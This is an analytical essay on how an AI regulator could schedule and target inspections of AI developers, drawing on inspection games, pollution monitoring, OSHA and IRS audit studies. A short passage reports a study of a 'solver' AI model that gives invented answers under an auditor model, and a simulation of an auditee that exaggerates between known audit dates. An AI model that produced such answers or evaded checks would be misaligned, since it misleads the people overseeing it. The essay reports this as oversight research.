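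Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that people miss this result because they treat an opponent like the weather, a mistake he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, but speeding can change where the police patrol. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, got the same result from two more complex models, one in which police and public each lack information about the other and one in which they have more options. Rival models of the same game have given different results.

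*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a game between two AI models, a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium, the rate of bad answers depends only on what the auditor gains or loses by checking, so a harsher penalty for the solver reduces checking and leaves bad answers as common as before. The proposed remedy is to keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. On a small language model, this cut invented answers to programming problems by as much as 52%. That result is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the claim that harsher penalties don't reduce bad answers.

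The paradox depends on several assumptions that may not hold for an AI regulator. One is that the regulator cuts its inspections when violations become rare, but the example regulator has staff for eight inspections a year whatever it finds. Under its even lottery, a large developer faces a 20% chance of inspection and an expected penalty of €48 million, so it violates. Raising the fine from €300 million to €320 million lifts the expected penalty above €51 million, and the developer complies, as Becker would predict.

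The fine must also be large enough that some probability of inspection would deter violations. The €15 million fine can't deter a small developer that stands to gain €13 million, however often inspectors come. Raising that fine to €20 million would reduce the violation rate from 100% to 5%, assuming the same costs to the regulator as in the table. Increases beyond €20 million would not lower the rate further.

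Another assumption is that the regulator doesn't care about the fine itself. If it kept the money, doubling the large developer's fine would reduce the violation rate from 1.25% to about 0.7%, because the regulator would have more reason to inspect. Paying inspectors out of fines is dangerous, though, and making inspections cheaper can have a similar effect. If each inspection cost €2 million, the equilibrium violation rate would halve from 5% to 2.5%. If a regulator does inspect compliant firms less, standard tests and ready-made secure access to models could therefore reduce violations more than a higher maximum fine, by lowering this cost.

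### One inspection over four quarters

The game so far is played once. Dresher's game has several periods and fewer inspections than periods, so the inspector must also decide when to use the inspections. Von Stengel (2016) solves a more general version in *Recursive Inspection Games*.

Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use in four quarters, and a developer wants to commit one violation. Each quarter, both decide at the same time whether to act. The developer sees every inspection, and an inspection always catches a violation in the same quarter. If the inspector misses a violation, the developer gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, the developer loses b and the inspector gains b, where b is the penalty factor, set here to 1. If there is no violation, both get 0.

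The inspector loses 1 with any fixed date that the developer knows. If the inspection will come in the fourth quarter, the developer violates before then, and if it will come in the first, the developer violates afterwards.

The solution works backward from the fourth quarter. If the inspection is still unused by then, the inspector uses it and the developer complies, so the result is 0.

In the third quarter, the inspector gains 1 by inspecting if the developer is violating. If the developer is complying, inspecting uses up the last inspection, and the inspector loses 1 when the developer violates safely in the fourth quarter. By waiting, the inspector loses 1 if the developer violates now and nothing if it complies. If p is the chance of inspection, the inspector's expected payoff is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if the developer violates now and −p if it complies. The inspector should make these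 equal, so that the developer gains nothing by choosing one over the other. That gives p = 1/3 and a value of −1/3.

The second quarter works the same way, except that waiting while the developer complies is now worth −1/3, the value just found. Repeating the step for the first quarter completes the plan:

| Quarter | Chance of inspection if none has happened yet | Value to the inspector from then on |
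|---|---|---|
| First | 1/5 | −3/5 |
| Second | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Third | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 |

With n quarters left and the inspection still unused, the inspector inspects with probability 1/(n + b), except in the last quarter, when the inspector always inspects. The value of the game is −(n − 1)/(n + b). If b = 1, then at the start of the year the inspection has a 20% chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a 40% chance of falling in the fourth.

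The value of −3/5 means that the developer still comes out well ahead. It can violate at once and succeed four times in five. Or it can wait until the inspector has visited. In three years out of five, the inspection happens before the fourth quarter, and the developer can then violate without risk.

An inspection deters a developer only while it is still to come, so a developer that has just had its only inspection of the year is the freest to break the rules. If it was inspected in January, it could release a new main model in July, knowing that nobody will test it until the next year. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, connect this to an old maxim, "The threat is more powerful than the execution".

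A second inspection is useful mainly because the developer can still be inspected after the first. By von Stengel's formula, increasing the number of inspections in four quarters from one to two reduces the inspector's expected loss from 0.60 to 0.27, and a third reduces it to 0.07. The inspector doesn't need to know how many violations the developer has planned, or whether some have already succeeded, because the best inspection probabilities are the same in every case. However, in a year with one inspection, a developer willing to violate as often as it can will gain twice as much as one that plans a single violation (1.2 instead of 0.6).

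An inspector has less reason to save an inspection for later if catching a violation doesn't stop the next one. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a company that can dump one truckload of toxic waste in a river each day for 20 days. It loses 1 each time the inspector catches it, and legal disposal costs 0.5 per load. An inspector who can watch on only one day should choose the first day with probability one half.

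A regulator that oversees many developers can avoid the problem of the used-up inspection by never giving any developer a fixed quota. If a developer instead faces a one-in-four chance of inspection each quarter, regardless of what happened before, it still receives one inspection a year on average, but its best expected gain falls from 0.6 to 0.5 because no quarter is safe. The number of inspections each developer receives would vary from year to year, but the regulator can keep the total constant. With 40 developers, it could draw two names every quarter from the full list, including those already inspected, and carry out exactly eight inspections a year. Ruling out a second visit within twelve months, though it might seem fairer, would give every inspected developer a safe period.

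### Announcing the odds and keeping to them

In the one-period game, the developer violated 5% of the time because the regulator's decision to inspect depended on what it expected to find. The regulator does better if it can announce its inspection probability in advance and be believed. This ability is called commitment, or inspector leadership, and Michael Maschler introduced it to inspection games in 1966.

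Suppose the regulator announces that it will inspect the large developer with a probability of 21%, slightly above the equilibrium rate. The developer now expects to lose a little from a violation, so it complies, and the violation rate falls from 5% to zero. The regulator's average cost falls from €5 million to €0.84 million, because it still pays for inspections but suffers no harm from violations.

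Commitment also removes the penalty paradox. If the fine doubles, the regulator can announce an inspection probability of 10.5%, which halves its costs again and still gets full compliance.

In the four-quarter game, commitment deters the developer only while an inspection remains, because after that the inspector has nothing left to threaten it with. Suppose, as Maschler did, that even a caught violation is a failure for the inspector, and suppose also that it is half as bad as one that succeeds. Von Stengel's formulas then imply that without commitment the developer violates at some point in about 94% of years. If the inspector commits to the same inspection probabilities, the developer complies until the inspection is used up, and violates afterwards in 60% of years.

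The promise is hard to keep. Once developers comply, each inspection looks like a waste of €4 million, and a regulator short of staff will be tempted to skip some. Von Stengel therefore imagines using a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds both sides can verify, to decide whether to inspect. Developers couldn't verify the odds just by counting visits. If the regulator kept a promise to give each of the five large developers a 21% chance of inspection a year, there would still be a 31% chance that it visited none of them in a given year. An outside witness to the draw, such as a court official or national auditor, would be more convincing. The regulator should publish the odds but keep the names of the chosen developers secret until inspectors arrive.

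*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that a nuclear inspector tells the other side its safeguards procedures beforehand, and concludes that under reasonable conditions the other side will comply. The IAEA's stated aim is to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection", so the speed of detection matters as well as its probability. It estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb components, from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. One random visit a year would do little against a violation that takes a week. For an AI developer, the equivalent period might be the time between skipping a safety test and releasing the model.

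Police at Los Angeles International Airport put commitment into daily use in 2007, when they began to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols with ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California. ARMOR treats the police as the leader in a game against attackers who can watch them for weeks before acting. It draws each schedule at random, with more weight on the more valuable targets. Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether the random schedules deter anyone. Customs patrols against smugglers' boats are another much-studied case, but Avenhaus and Krieger found no real applications in the open literature, though they assume that some exist and may be confidential.

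### What happens when the schedule is known

The best evidence that people exploit predictable checks comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. Many official monitors of fine particles run only one day in six to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes each year's dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution around 1,193 of these sites on the other five days.

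The air held 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. No natural process follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is almost certainly the cause. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day, and at 490 places the gap disappeared after their monitors closed.

The average gap was only 1.6%, but it was much larger when a county was at risk of breaking the federal limit. A county that breaks the limit faces tighter controls on its factories and may lose highway money. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the level of the annual standard, and Zou found no gap when the air was far cleaner than required. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking residents to drive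 less and save energy.

The ability to change behaviour quickly also made a difference. Large gaps were more common where many people worked in wood products, an industry whose plants run at about 60% of capacity and can shift production between days. Power stations emit more, but many run around the clock and can't easily stop for a day. The same should hold for AI developers. A company can tighten its access controls or put more staff on monitoring for the week of an inspection and relax afterwards, but it can't retrain last year's model in that time. Surprise is therefore most useful for checking conduct that a developer can change temporarily, and a regulator can check most other things just as well by appointment.

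Zou considers random monitoring days but sees practical problems. Staff must collect filters and take them to a laboratory, and if officials drew the dates in advance, local governments might pass them on to polluters. More frequent checks may be simpler. Where monitors ran one day in three, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the agency's 1993 estimates, a site that monitored every day cost $41,000 a year, about twice as much as one that monitored every sixth day.

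A random schedule won't help much if the party being inspected controls the measuring equipment. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments shut down air-quality monitors when they forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 American monitors, they found clusters that fit this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI regulator that relies on the developer's own logs has the same weakness.

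For AI, the closest thing to a test is a computer simulation. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a performance figure 12 times to an auditor that can check some of the reports. The auditor may check every third report or check four at random. It may instead check two scheduled reports and, if it finds a large enough error, check every report from then on.

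All three auditors catch a company that always exaggerates. The random auditor takes 1.3 rounds on average, the periodic one 2 and the suspicious one 4, though these differences mostly reflect when each makes its first check. Over the whole period, the suspicious auditor leaves half as much exaggeration unchecked as the other two.

None of these schedules catches a company that knows the audit dates and exaggerates only between them. The random schedule fails as badly as the periodic one if the auditor publishes the dates in advance, and the suspicious auditor never finds the error that would make it check more often. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random dates secret, the auditor caught the company in all 30 runs, whether the company exaggerated constantly or tried to guess the dates.

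The simulation can't show how real companies behave, because it has no penalties or profits and its company never changes its method. The failure under a published schedule also follows directly from how the researchers defined that company. But the simulation makes clear that an auditor gains nothing from drawing dates at random if the company learns them in advance.

Predictable inspections are sometimes better. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer who wants a worker to keep working on a long project and dismisses them if an inspection finds them idle. Regular inspections are best if effort mainly brings a breakthrough sooner, and random ones are best if effort mainly delays a breakdown. Safety work at an AI developer mostly delays breakdowns, so the result favors random inspections.

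### Defending a lottery after a disaster

A large developer with a 21% yearly chance of inspection has a 79% chance of not being inspected in a given year. If its model causes a disaster in a year when it wasn't inspected, the head of the regulator must explain to parliament why inspectors spent that year at smaller companies. The true answer would be that the developer wasn't randomly selected, but saying so would probably end the regulator's career.

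Officials have reason to avoid this position. A witness before the Canadian parliament's transport committee supported unannounced inspections where they are useful but said that "unannounced is very different from unplanned" (testimony recorded on openparliament.ca). The witness saw little use for unplanned inspections, arguing that inspectors should go where they can do the most good.

A weighted lottery is still a plan, because the regulator decides how likely each developer is to be inspected, gives the more dangerous ones higher odds, and leaves only the final draw to chance. It can defend those odds to parliament before anything goes wrong. With eight inspections for 40 developers, any rule leaves at least 32 uninspected each year, and under a fixed rule those developers also know they will not be inspected. I doubt this argument would calm an angry committee, but legislators who had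 approved the odds beforehand would find it harder to blame the draw.

The regulator can also inspect the most dangerous developers every year and randomize only the date and subject of each inspection, as long as it might inspect the same developer again that year.

European law limits how far the AI Office can surprise developers with an evaluation. Before it evaluates a model, the Office must take steps, including giving the developer its reasons, that warn the developer an evaluation may be coming. It is an open legal question whether "drawn by lot at published odds" would count as a reason. The Office has more freedom over information requests, and it could choose some of their recipients and topics at random.

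### Developers that do not calculate

Companies don't solve equations to decide whether to break a rule, and many violations aren't deliberate. This is a serious objection to the penalty paradox, which depends on both sides adjusting until they reach the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that players in their game who adjust gradually don't generally converge to the equilibrium. A regulator and its developers might instead go through cycles, with inspections increasing after each scandal and slowly declining once everyone complies.

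The objection weakens the case for random inspection much less, because the inspector's plan limits what any developer can gain, however it makes its decisions. In the four-quarter game, no strategy earns the developer more than 0.6 on average. A developer that always violates in the fourth quarter, without watching the inspector, earns only 0.2, because there is a 40% chance that the inspection falls in that quarter. Developers can also exploit a fixed schedule without any mathematics, as the American counties did with only a calendar.

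Unpredictability has no advantage against a developer that breaks a rule through carelessness or lack of staff. Such a developer doesn't plan around inspections, so it will be in breach whenever the inspectors arrive. If the regulator can tell which developers are likely to be careless or understaffed, it will find more violations by inspecting them than by choosing at random.

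## Choosing developers by predicted risk

Targeting means using information about developers to choose which ones to inspect, instead of choosing at random. For example, a regulator could inspect the developers with the worst paperwork, since late or missing documents are one sign that a developer is careless or understaffed. But the developer most likely to break a rule isn't always the one most worth inspecting. It may be too small to do much harm, or inspectors may be unable to prevent the harm even if they find the violation.

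A risk score is a number that ranks developers by how much the regulator expects an inspection of each to achieve. It can be calculated like this:

risk score = chance of violation × harm × chance that inspection prevents the harm ÷ cost of inspection

The harm is the damage that the violation would do if nobody stopped it. The chance of preventing it depends on the detection rate and on whether the regulator can still act in time. The cost is mostly inspectors' time. Take three invented developers:

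| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of violation | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Harm (€ million) | 500 | 20 | 100 |
| Chance that inspection prevents the harm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cost of inspection (person-years) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of violation × harm | 50 | 12 | 30 |
| Risk score | 12.5 | 9.6 | 3 |

Developer A might be a large company with good safety staff, and Developer B might be a start-up that has skipped several required steps. Developer C has already let the public download its model's weights, so the regulator can't recall the copies no matter what its inspectors find.

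If the regulator ranks the three by chance of violation alone, the order is B, C, A. If it multiplies that chance by the harm, the order is A, C, B. The full score gives A, B, C. C comes second in the first two rankings but last in the full one because inspecting it would prevent so little harm.

Dividing by the person-years an inspection takes makes the score a measure of harm prevented per person-year. Inspecting A prevents €12.5 million of harm per person-year on average. If inspecting A took three person-years instead of two, its score would fall to 8.3 and B would rank first.

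The score counts only the harm an inspection would prevent at the inspected developer, so it leaves out deterrence. To keep some threat of inspection over low-scoring developers, the regulator can choose whom to inspect by a lottery that gives developers with higher scores a higher chance of selection.

### Targeted and random inspections in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits and a regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, that can close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. Pollution is high anyway. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Board to test whether more inspections would help, and whether it mattered who chose which plants to inspect.

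The researchers divided 960 plants at random into two equal groups. In one, the Board's officials kept choosing which plants to inspect. In the other, the researchers added enough inspections to roughly double the usual rate, and officials did not choose where the extra ones went. Every plant in this second group was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials. That averages about three visits a year. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant belonged to.

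Doubling the inspections achieved very little. *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) reports that 61% of pollution readings at comparison plants were within the legal limit in the researchers' survey at the end. The extra inspections raised this by about 4 percentage points, an effect small enough that chance could just about explain it. The extra inspections had no detectable effect on the share of readings below twice the limit, which suggests that the plants that improved had mostly been just over the limit. A letter sent to some plants shortly before the survey, reminding them of their obligations, also made no detectable difference. Danish taxpayers did respond to letters, but those letters threatened an audit.

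The most likely explanation is that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections of plants that officials chose, and the Board seldom pursued plants that weren't extreme violators. In the comparison group, the Board's next step was to leave the plant alone 83% of the time, though it did this less often when the last reading was far above the limit.

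When officials chose which plants to inspect, they focused heavily on those they expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. In simulations, the inspections that officials targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

That figure is less certain than the experimental result because it comes from a mathematical model of how plants and officials behave, which the researchers fitted to the data. The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way of choosing them, and no group received extra inspections chosen by officials. Still, the weak effect of the random visits is hard to explain if targeting made no difference.

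The officials managed this with very poor information. Plants differed widely in how much they polluted, and the model implies that officials could see less than 2% of the variation not explained by region and a few other basic facts. In the simulations, a regulator that could see little did best when it concentrated its inspections on the few plants that looked dirtiest. A regulator that could see more did better to include moderately dirty plants, because some of them could clean up cheaply.

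Officials also seem to have known things that were not in their files. Duflo and colleagues never gave the Board their survey readings. Yet over the following year, comparison plants with survey readings at least five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections than those within the limit. The average was 1.4. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the Board's own recent readings and penalties. Perhaps the inspectors had heard complaints or noticed the smoke.

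### Past, predicted and preventable harm

The Board's officials targeted plants they thought were dirty. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, used a written rule. From 1999 to 2014, one of its programmes sent inspectors to workplaces that had reported high injury rates. Each year OSHA surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces in hazardous industries, then put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates on a first list and the next 7,000 on a second. Many local offices could not inspect every workplace on their list, so a computer chose which ones to inspect at random.

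*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that lottery to compare workplaces that OSHA picked with similar ones that it did not. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The paper then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would avert. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was predicted to avert the most, and almost that many by inspecting those with the most predicted injuries.

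OSHA's own lists did worse because they relied on old injury data. The 2008 list used injuries from 2006, so a workplace with a bad record might have fixed the problem by the time an inspector arrived. The three researchers also write in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, that the workplaces with the worst records are not necessarily those where an inspection will reduce injuries most. An AI developer that replaces its main model every six months would have replaced it four times in the roughly two years OSHA took to act on an injury report.

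When Johnson and colleagues trained their programs only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and tested them on the lists from 2007 to 2010, both ways of targeting still helped, so hindsight does not explain the gains. Ranking by predicted injuries did at least as well as ranking by predicted benefit.

A regulator that can't estimate how much harm its inspections prevent may therefore lose little by ranking on expected harm alone. But this probably works for workplaces because an inspector can do some good in almost any factory, for example by having a guard fitted to a machine. AI developers may differ much more in how much an inspection can help. Ranking by expected harm would send inspectors to C before B, even though C's weights can already be freely downloaded. An AI regulator should therefore keep the harm an inspection could prevent in the score, even if it can only sort developers into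 those where it could still prevent the harm and those where it is too late.

The size of OSHA's effect is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, an inspection reduced serious injuries by only 4%, or 0.8 injuries, over four years, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the study, calls this estimate conservative because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even on the lower estimate it spent only about $4,250 per serious injury prevented.

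Reported harm can also mislead a regulator about which firms to inspect. A University of Pennsylvania researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform argued that relying on injury rates sends OSHA to many firms that obey every rule but have had accidents anyway. It also makes OSHA less likely to inspect firms that underreport injuries and firms with dangerous conditions that have not yet hurt anyone. An AI regulator should worry most about the last group, because it needs to identify developers likely to cause a catastrophe before one happens.

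### What tax audits bring in, and from whom

Tax offices can measure the benefit of an inspection in money, which makes their scores easier to check. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, found that each dollar the US tax office spent on audits brought in $2.17 at first, or $6.30 for audits of the richest 0.1% of taxpayers. Those audits cost more, but the extra revenue more than made up for it. A tax office that spent its budget on the cheapest audits would have collected less.

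People who had been audited paid more tax in the following years, which brought in at least three times as much as the audits themselves. When both are counted, each dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yielded more than $12, and each dollar spent auditing the poorer half yielded $5. An AI regulator should likewise count an inspection's effect on the developer's next few models as well as on the model inspected.

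In the same research, Boning and colleagues conclude that an additional audit would have returned more per dollar than the average one. Between the tax years 2010 and 2014, the number of audits fell by 40% and revenue from audits hardly changed, but the savings were also small because audits are cheaper to run in bulk. This casts doubt on the common assumption that an agency uses its first inspections on the best targets and gets less from each one it adds. A small AI regulator may be in a similar position, because once it has paid for secure computers and test software, its ninth inspection should cost less than its first.

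How much a score achieves also depends on what the agency uses it to find. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate that the US tax office audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others, even though it does not record taxpayers' race. They inferred race from names and neighbourhoods in records of about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits.

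Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. The tax office designed its main selection program for this group to find people who claimed too much credit. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other programs. A program designed to find the largest total of unpaid tax would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants. It would also have found more unpaid tax, though each audit would have cost more.

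The difference arises because Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different mistakes. The claimants who owed most tended to have undeclared business income, and most of them were not Black. A program that checks only credits misses much of what they owe. Black claimants seem to have broken the rules on claiming children more often, and those errors show up almost entirely in the credit. The disparity could have arisen without anyone intending it, because it followed in large part from a decision about which kind of error to pursue.

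An AI regulator could do something similar to small developers. In the earlier example, half of the ten small developers with missing documents were breaking a safety rule, compared with a tenth of the others, so a score that predicts violations would pick only small developers. But if a violation at a large developer would do a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm is twenty times as high at a large developer (0.1 × 100 = 10) as at a small one with missing documents (0.5 × 1 = 0.5). The regulator should then inspect the large developers first, unless inspecting one takes more than twenty times as much work or is much less likely to prevent the harm.

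The quality of the data can also differ between groups. Elzayn and colleagues found that the racial gap was wider than differences in wrongly claimed credits would explain, perhaps because the tax office's information about who looks after a child predicts errors less well for some families than for others. A score that relied on English-language safety reports might similarly misjudge Chinese developers.

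### What could go into a score for AI developers

Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, mainly measure how much harm a model could cause. A regulator can run some of these tests through the interface that customers use, without opening an inspection. However, a dangerous capability is not a violation, and the developer with the most capable model may also guard it best. The regulator should give less weight to results that only the developer reports.

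The number of users matters for some harms and hardly at all for others. If two developers' chatbots each give bad medical advice once in a million conversations, the developer with a hundred times as many conversations will do a hundred times as much damage. But one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and some models can do harm before they have any customers. A regulator that looked only at user numbers would have had no warning of the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a test.

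Incidents can suggest that a developer is breaking the rules, but a developer will also report more of them if it watches its models closely or has more users. In *Risk-based regulation for all*, Ribas and Bermudez (2022) propose a way to adjust for size, which they tried on complaints to Brazil's telecommunications regulator. They divide each town's complaint rate by the rate they would expect from the towns most closely connected to it. A town with two complaints per million customers where they expected one gets a ratio of 2, and a town with 101 where they expected 100 gets 1.01. Inspectors go first to the towns with the highest ratios, where the problem is probably local.

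An AI regulator could compare each developer's incidents with the number it would expect from a developer of that size and type. This comparison is unreliable when the expected number is small. If a small developer would normally have one incident a year, it has about a 26% chance of having two or more through bad luck alone. Among 35 such developers, about nine would have at least twice the expected number in any given year.

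Weak security affects several parts of the score at once. If a thief can copy a model's weights, the possible harm no longer depends on how carefully the developer behaves. No order to the developer can undo a theft, so the regulator gains most by inspecting early. Security also changes more slowly than many other factors, so last year's answers may still be useful.

A regulator can observe a refusal to cooperate without extra work. Each year OSHA added to its inspection lists some workplaces that had not answered its survey or had reported very few injuries, so workplaces could not count on avoiding inspectors by staying silent. The AI Office seems to have followed a similar rule in sending its copyright letters in August. Some refusals will have innocent reasons, such as a lawyer's caution about trade secrets.

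A developer can even lower its score, and so its chance of being inspected, by obstructing inspectors. If making every request difficult doubles the cost of inspecting it, its score halves. The regulator should therefore divide by what the same kind of inspection would cost at a cooperative developer.

### Scoring with almost no past violations

The studies of workplaces and taxes used a great deal of data. Johnson and colleagues used about 16,000 cases in which a workplace had taken part in OSHA's lottery. The example regulator, with 8 inspections a year, would need 2,000 years to collect as many.

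The regulator would struggle to confirm even that developers with a recent incident are more likely to break safety rules. Suppose that 30% of them are breaking a rule, compared with 15% of other developers, which would make an incident an excellent warning sign. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, the regulator would need to inspect about 120 developers of each kind. Those 240 inspections would take 30 years, by which time the earliest results would describe obsolete models.

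An AI regulator will therefore have to rely mainly on expert judgement for the numbers in its score, and it should check how much the ranking depends on them. A ranks ahead of B if A's chance of violation is 10%, but falls behind if the true figure is below 7.7%. No expert can reliably tell 7% from 10% for an event that has hardly ever happened. C's last place is less sensitive to the estimates, since C would overtake B only if inspecting C were more than three times as likely to prevent the harm than estimated.

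The risk predictions are too imprecise to rank developers from first to fortieth. It makes more sense to sort them into three or four broad bands and give everyone in a band the same chance of inspection. In this example, A and B would be in the same band, and the regulator would choose between them by lottery.

The evidence from Gujarat and OSHA suggests that even a rough score is worth having. The Board's officials could see almost nothing of what made one plant dirtier than another, yet they still seem to have achieved far more than random inspections would have. But they had visited the same plants for years and could take readings from a chimney. Nobody knows whether signs of trouble at AI developers are as informative as those visits and readings.

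Guesses about catastrophes can also outweigh every other factor in the score. If the regulator believes that a violation at any of the five large developers could do a thousand times as much harm as one at a small developer, those five will lead the ranking every year, even if they have had few incidents and their security and paperwork are good. The score would then be useful mainly for choosing among the other 35 developers.

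A score also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) makes this point about American agencies that use AI to enforce rules. Experience suggests that assessing risks in advance works better for predictable, easily measured harms than for "unknown unknowns", and Karanicolas advises agencies to consider worst cases even when they seem unlikely. This gives an AI regulator a reason to reserve an inspection or two each year for developers with low scores.

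### Inspectors' judgement and favouritism

The best evidence for letting inspectors choose comes from Gujarat, where officials picked better targets than random selection would have. They seem to have used information that no formula would have included. An experienced AI inspector might notice that a developer's safety staff keep resigning, or that its answers have become vaguer since the last meeting.

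The argument against this is that the public rarely sees these choices. Ribas and Bermudez note that courts usually can't review how a regulator monitors a market, which makes such decisions easier to influence improperly. They want methods that are objective, simple to use and easy to explain. Corruption is also possible. In their model of what an inspection costs a polluting plant, Duflo and colleagues included any bribes the plant might pay.

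With AI developers, the pressure is more likely to come from politics and business. There are few large developers, and a minister who hopes that one of them will build a data centre may not want that developer inspected this year. An inspector may hope to work for one of them later. A developer may also want the regulator to inspect its rival, because answering inspectors takes up senior engineers' time. Even honest officials may find it easier to trust the companies whose staff they meet most often, as the AI Office may have done when it spared some developers its security questions.

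Strict rules would prevent some of this, but they would also stop inspectors from using what they know. A better arrangement is to let inspectors move a developer up or down one band, provided they write down the reason before the draw. An outside body, such as the national audit office, can then check whether the same companies keep moving down. A regulator of 40 companies might make five such changes a year, and an auditor could read all the reasons in an afternoon.

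The case for machine learning is also weaker here because the small numbers would give a model little data to learn from. OSHA's researchers also admit that machine learning can be hard to explain to the people it affects. Experts can fill in the four parts of the score by hand, and a developer that objects to its band can dispute a particular number.

### Whether to publish the criteria

Agencies differ in how much they reveal about how they choose whom to inspect. The US tax office keeps the details of its selection programs secret so that taxpayers can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit. It has disclosed a few, such as its use of birth and child custody records. Employers, by contrast, could work out that their injury reports affected their chance of an OSHA inspection, but they didn't learn they were on a list until an inspector arrived unannounced.

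Karanicolas recommends that agencies withhold information only where publishing it would clearly harm enforcement and the harm would outweigh the public's interest in knowing. Openness can also help deterrence. If developers know that poor security raises their odds of inspection, some will improve their security.

That is a kind of gaming, but the regulator wants it. Criteria cause trouble when a developer can satisfy them just by changing what it reports. Suppose that reporting an incident raises a large developer's inspection probability from 10% to 30%. If the developer is breaking a rule, reporting the incident raises its expected penalty by €48 million, using the earlier detection rate of 80% and fine of €300 million. To remove the incentive to hide incidents, a regulator that discovers one in four hidden incidents needs a separate fine of more than €192 million for hiding one.

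OSHA faced the same problem, so it compared a random sample of employers' survey answers with the injury logs they had to keep, and could impose large fines for false answers. Johnson and colleagues report that these checks found little misreporting. However, they cite other research in which small employers left out more injuries than large ones, and employers of every size were more likely to omit less serious injuries. The checks also could not catch injuries that workers never mentioned to their employer.

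An AI regulator could publish its criteria, its risk bands and the odds of inspection in each band, but keep secret anything that would help a developer pass a test without being safer, such as the exact questions put to a model. It should also rely most on facts that are hard to fake. Hiding poor security for model weights from outside testers, for example, is harder than leaving an incident out of a report.

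## Random inspections as a way to learn what the risk score misses

A risk score can send inspectors to the wrong developers for years without anyone noticing. Suppose the example regulator (40 developers, 8 full inspections a year) believes that missing documents are the best sign of a safety violation, so it sends every inspection to the ten developers with missing documents. Three of the ten are breaking the safety rule. Inspectors find 2.4 violations a year on average, and the belief seems right. But if 12 of the other 30 developers are breaking the rule too, the same eight inspections would find an average of 3.2 violations a year among them. The regulator can't learn this because it never inspects those developers.

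Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. The "label" here is whether a developer is breaking the rule, and the regulator learns it only for the developers it inspects. More inspections of the same kind don't help. After ten years the regulator would have 80 results, all about developers with missing documents. If it used those results to update its score, each violation would raise the scores of developers like the ones it already inspects, and nothing would raise the scores of the rest.

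Inspecting some developers at random lets the regulator learn what its risk score misses, because the choice doesn't depend on what the regulator already believes. Random selection also keeps developers from predicting inspections, but that benefit is separate from learning.

### How the US tax office tests its own score

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax office, uses ordinary audits to collect unpaid tax. It chooses many of them with a score called DIF (Discriminant Function), which estimates how likely a return is to need a large correction. A separate National Research Program audits a sample of returns to find out how common errors are. The IRS uses the results to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time, and to update the DIF formula.

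The program traditionally used a stratified random sample. The IRS sorted returns into groups by features such as income and self-employment, then chose at random within each group. One return in the sample can represent thousands of similar ones, so examiners record even the smallest errors, including those that cost the taxpayer money. The IRS's *4.22.1 National Research Program Overview* (2023) describes audits that find no errors as just as important as those that find large ones. Building a formula to recognise inaccurate returns requires accurate ones for comparison.

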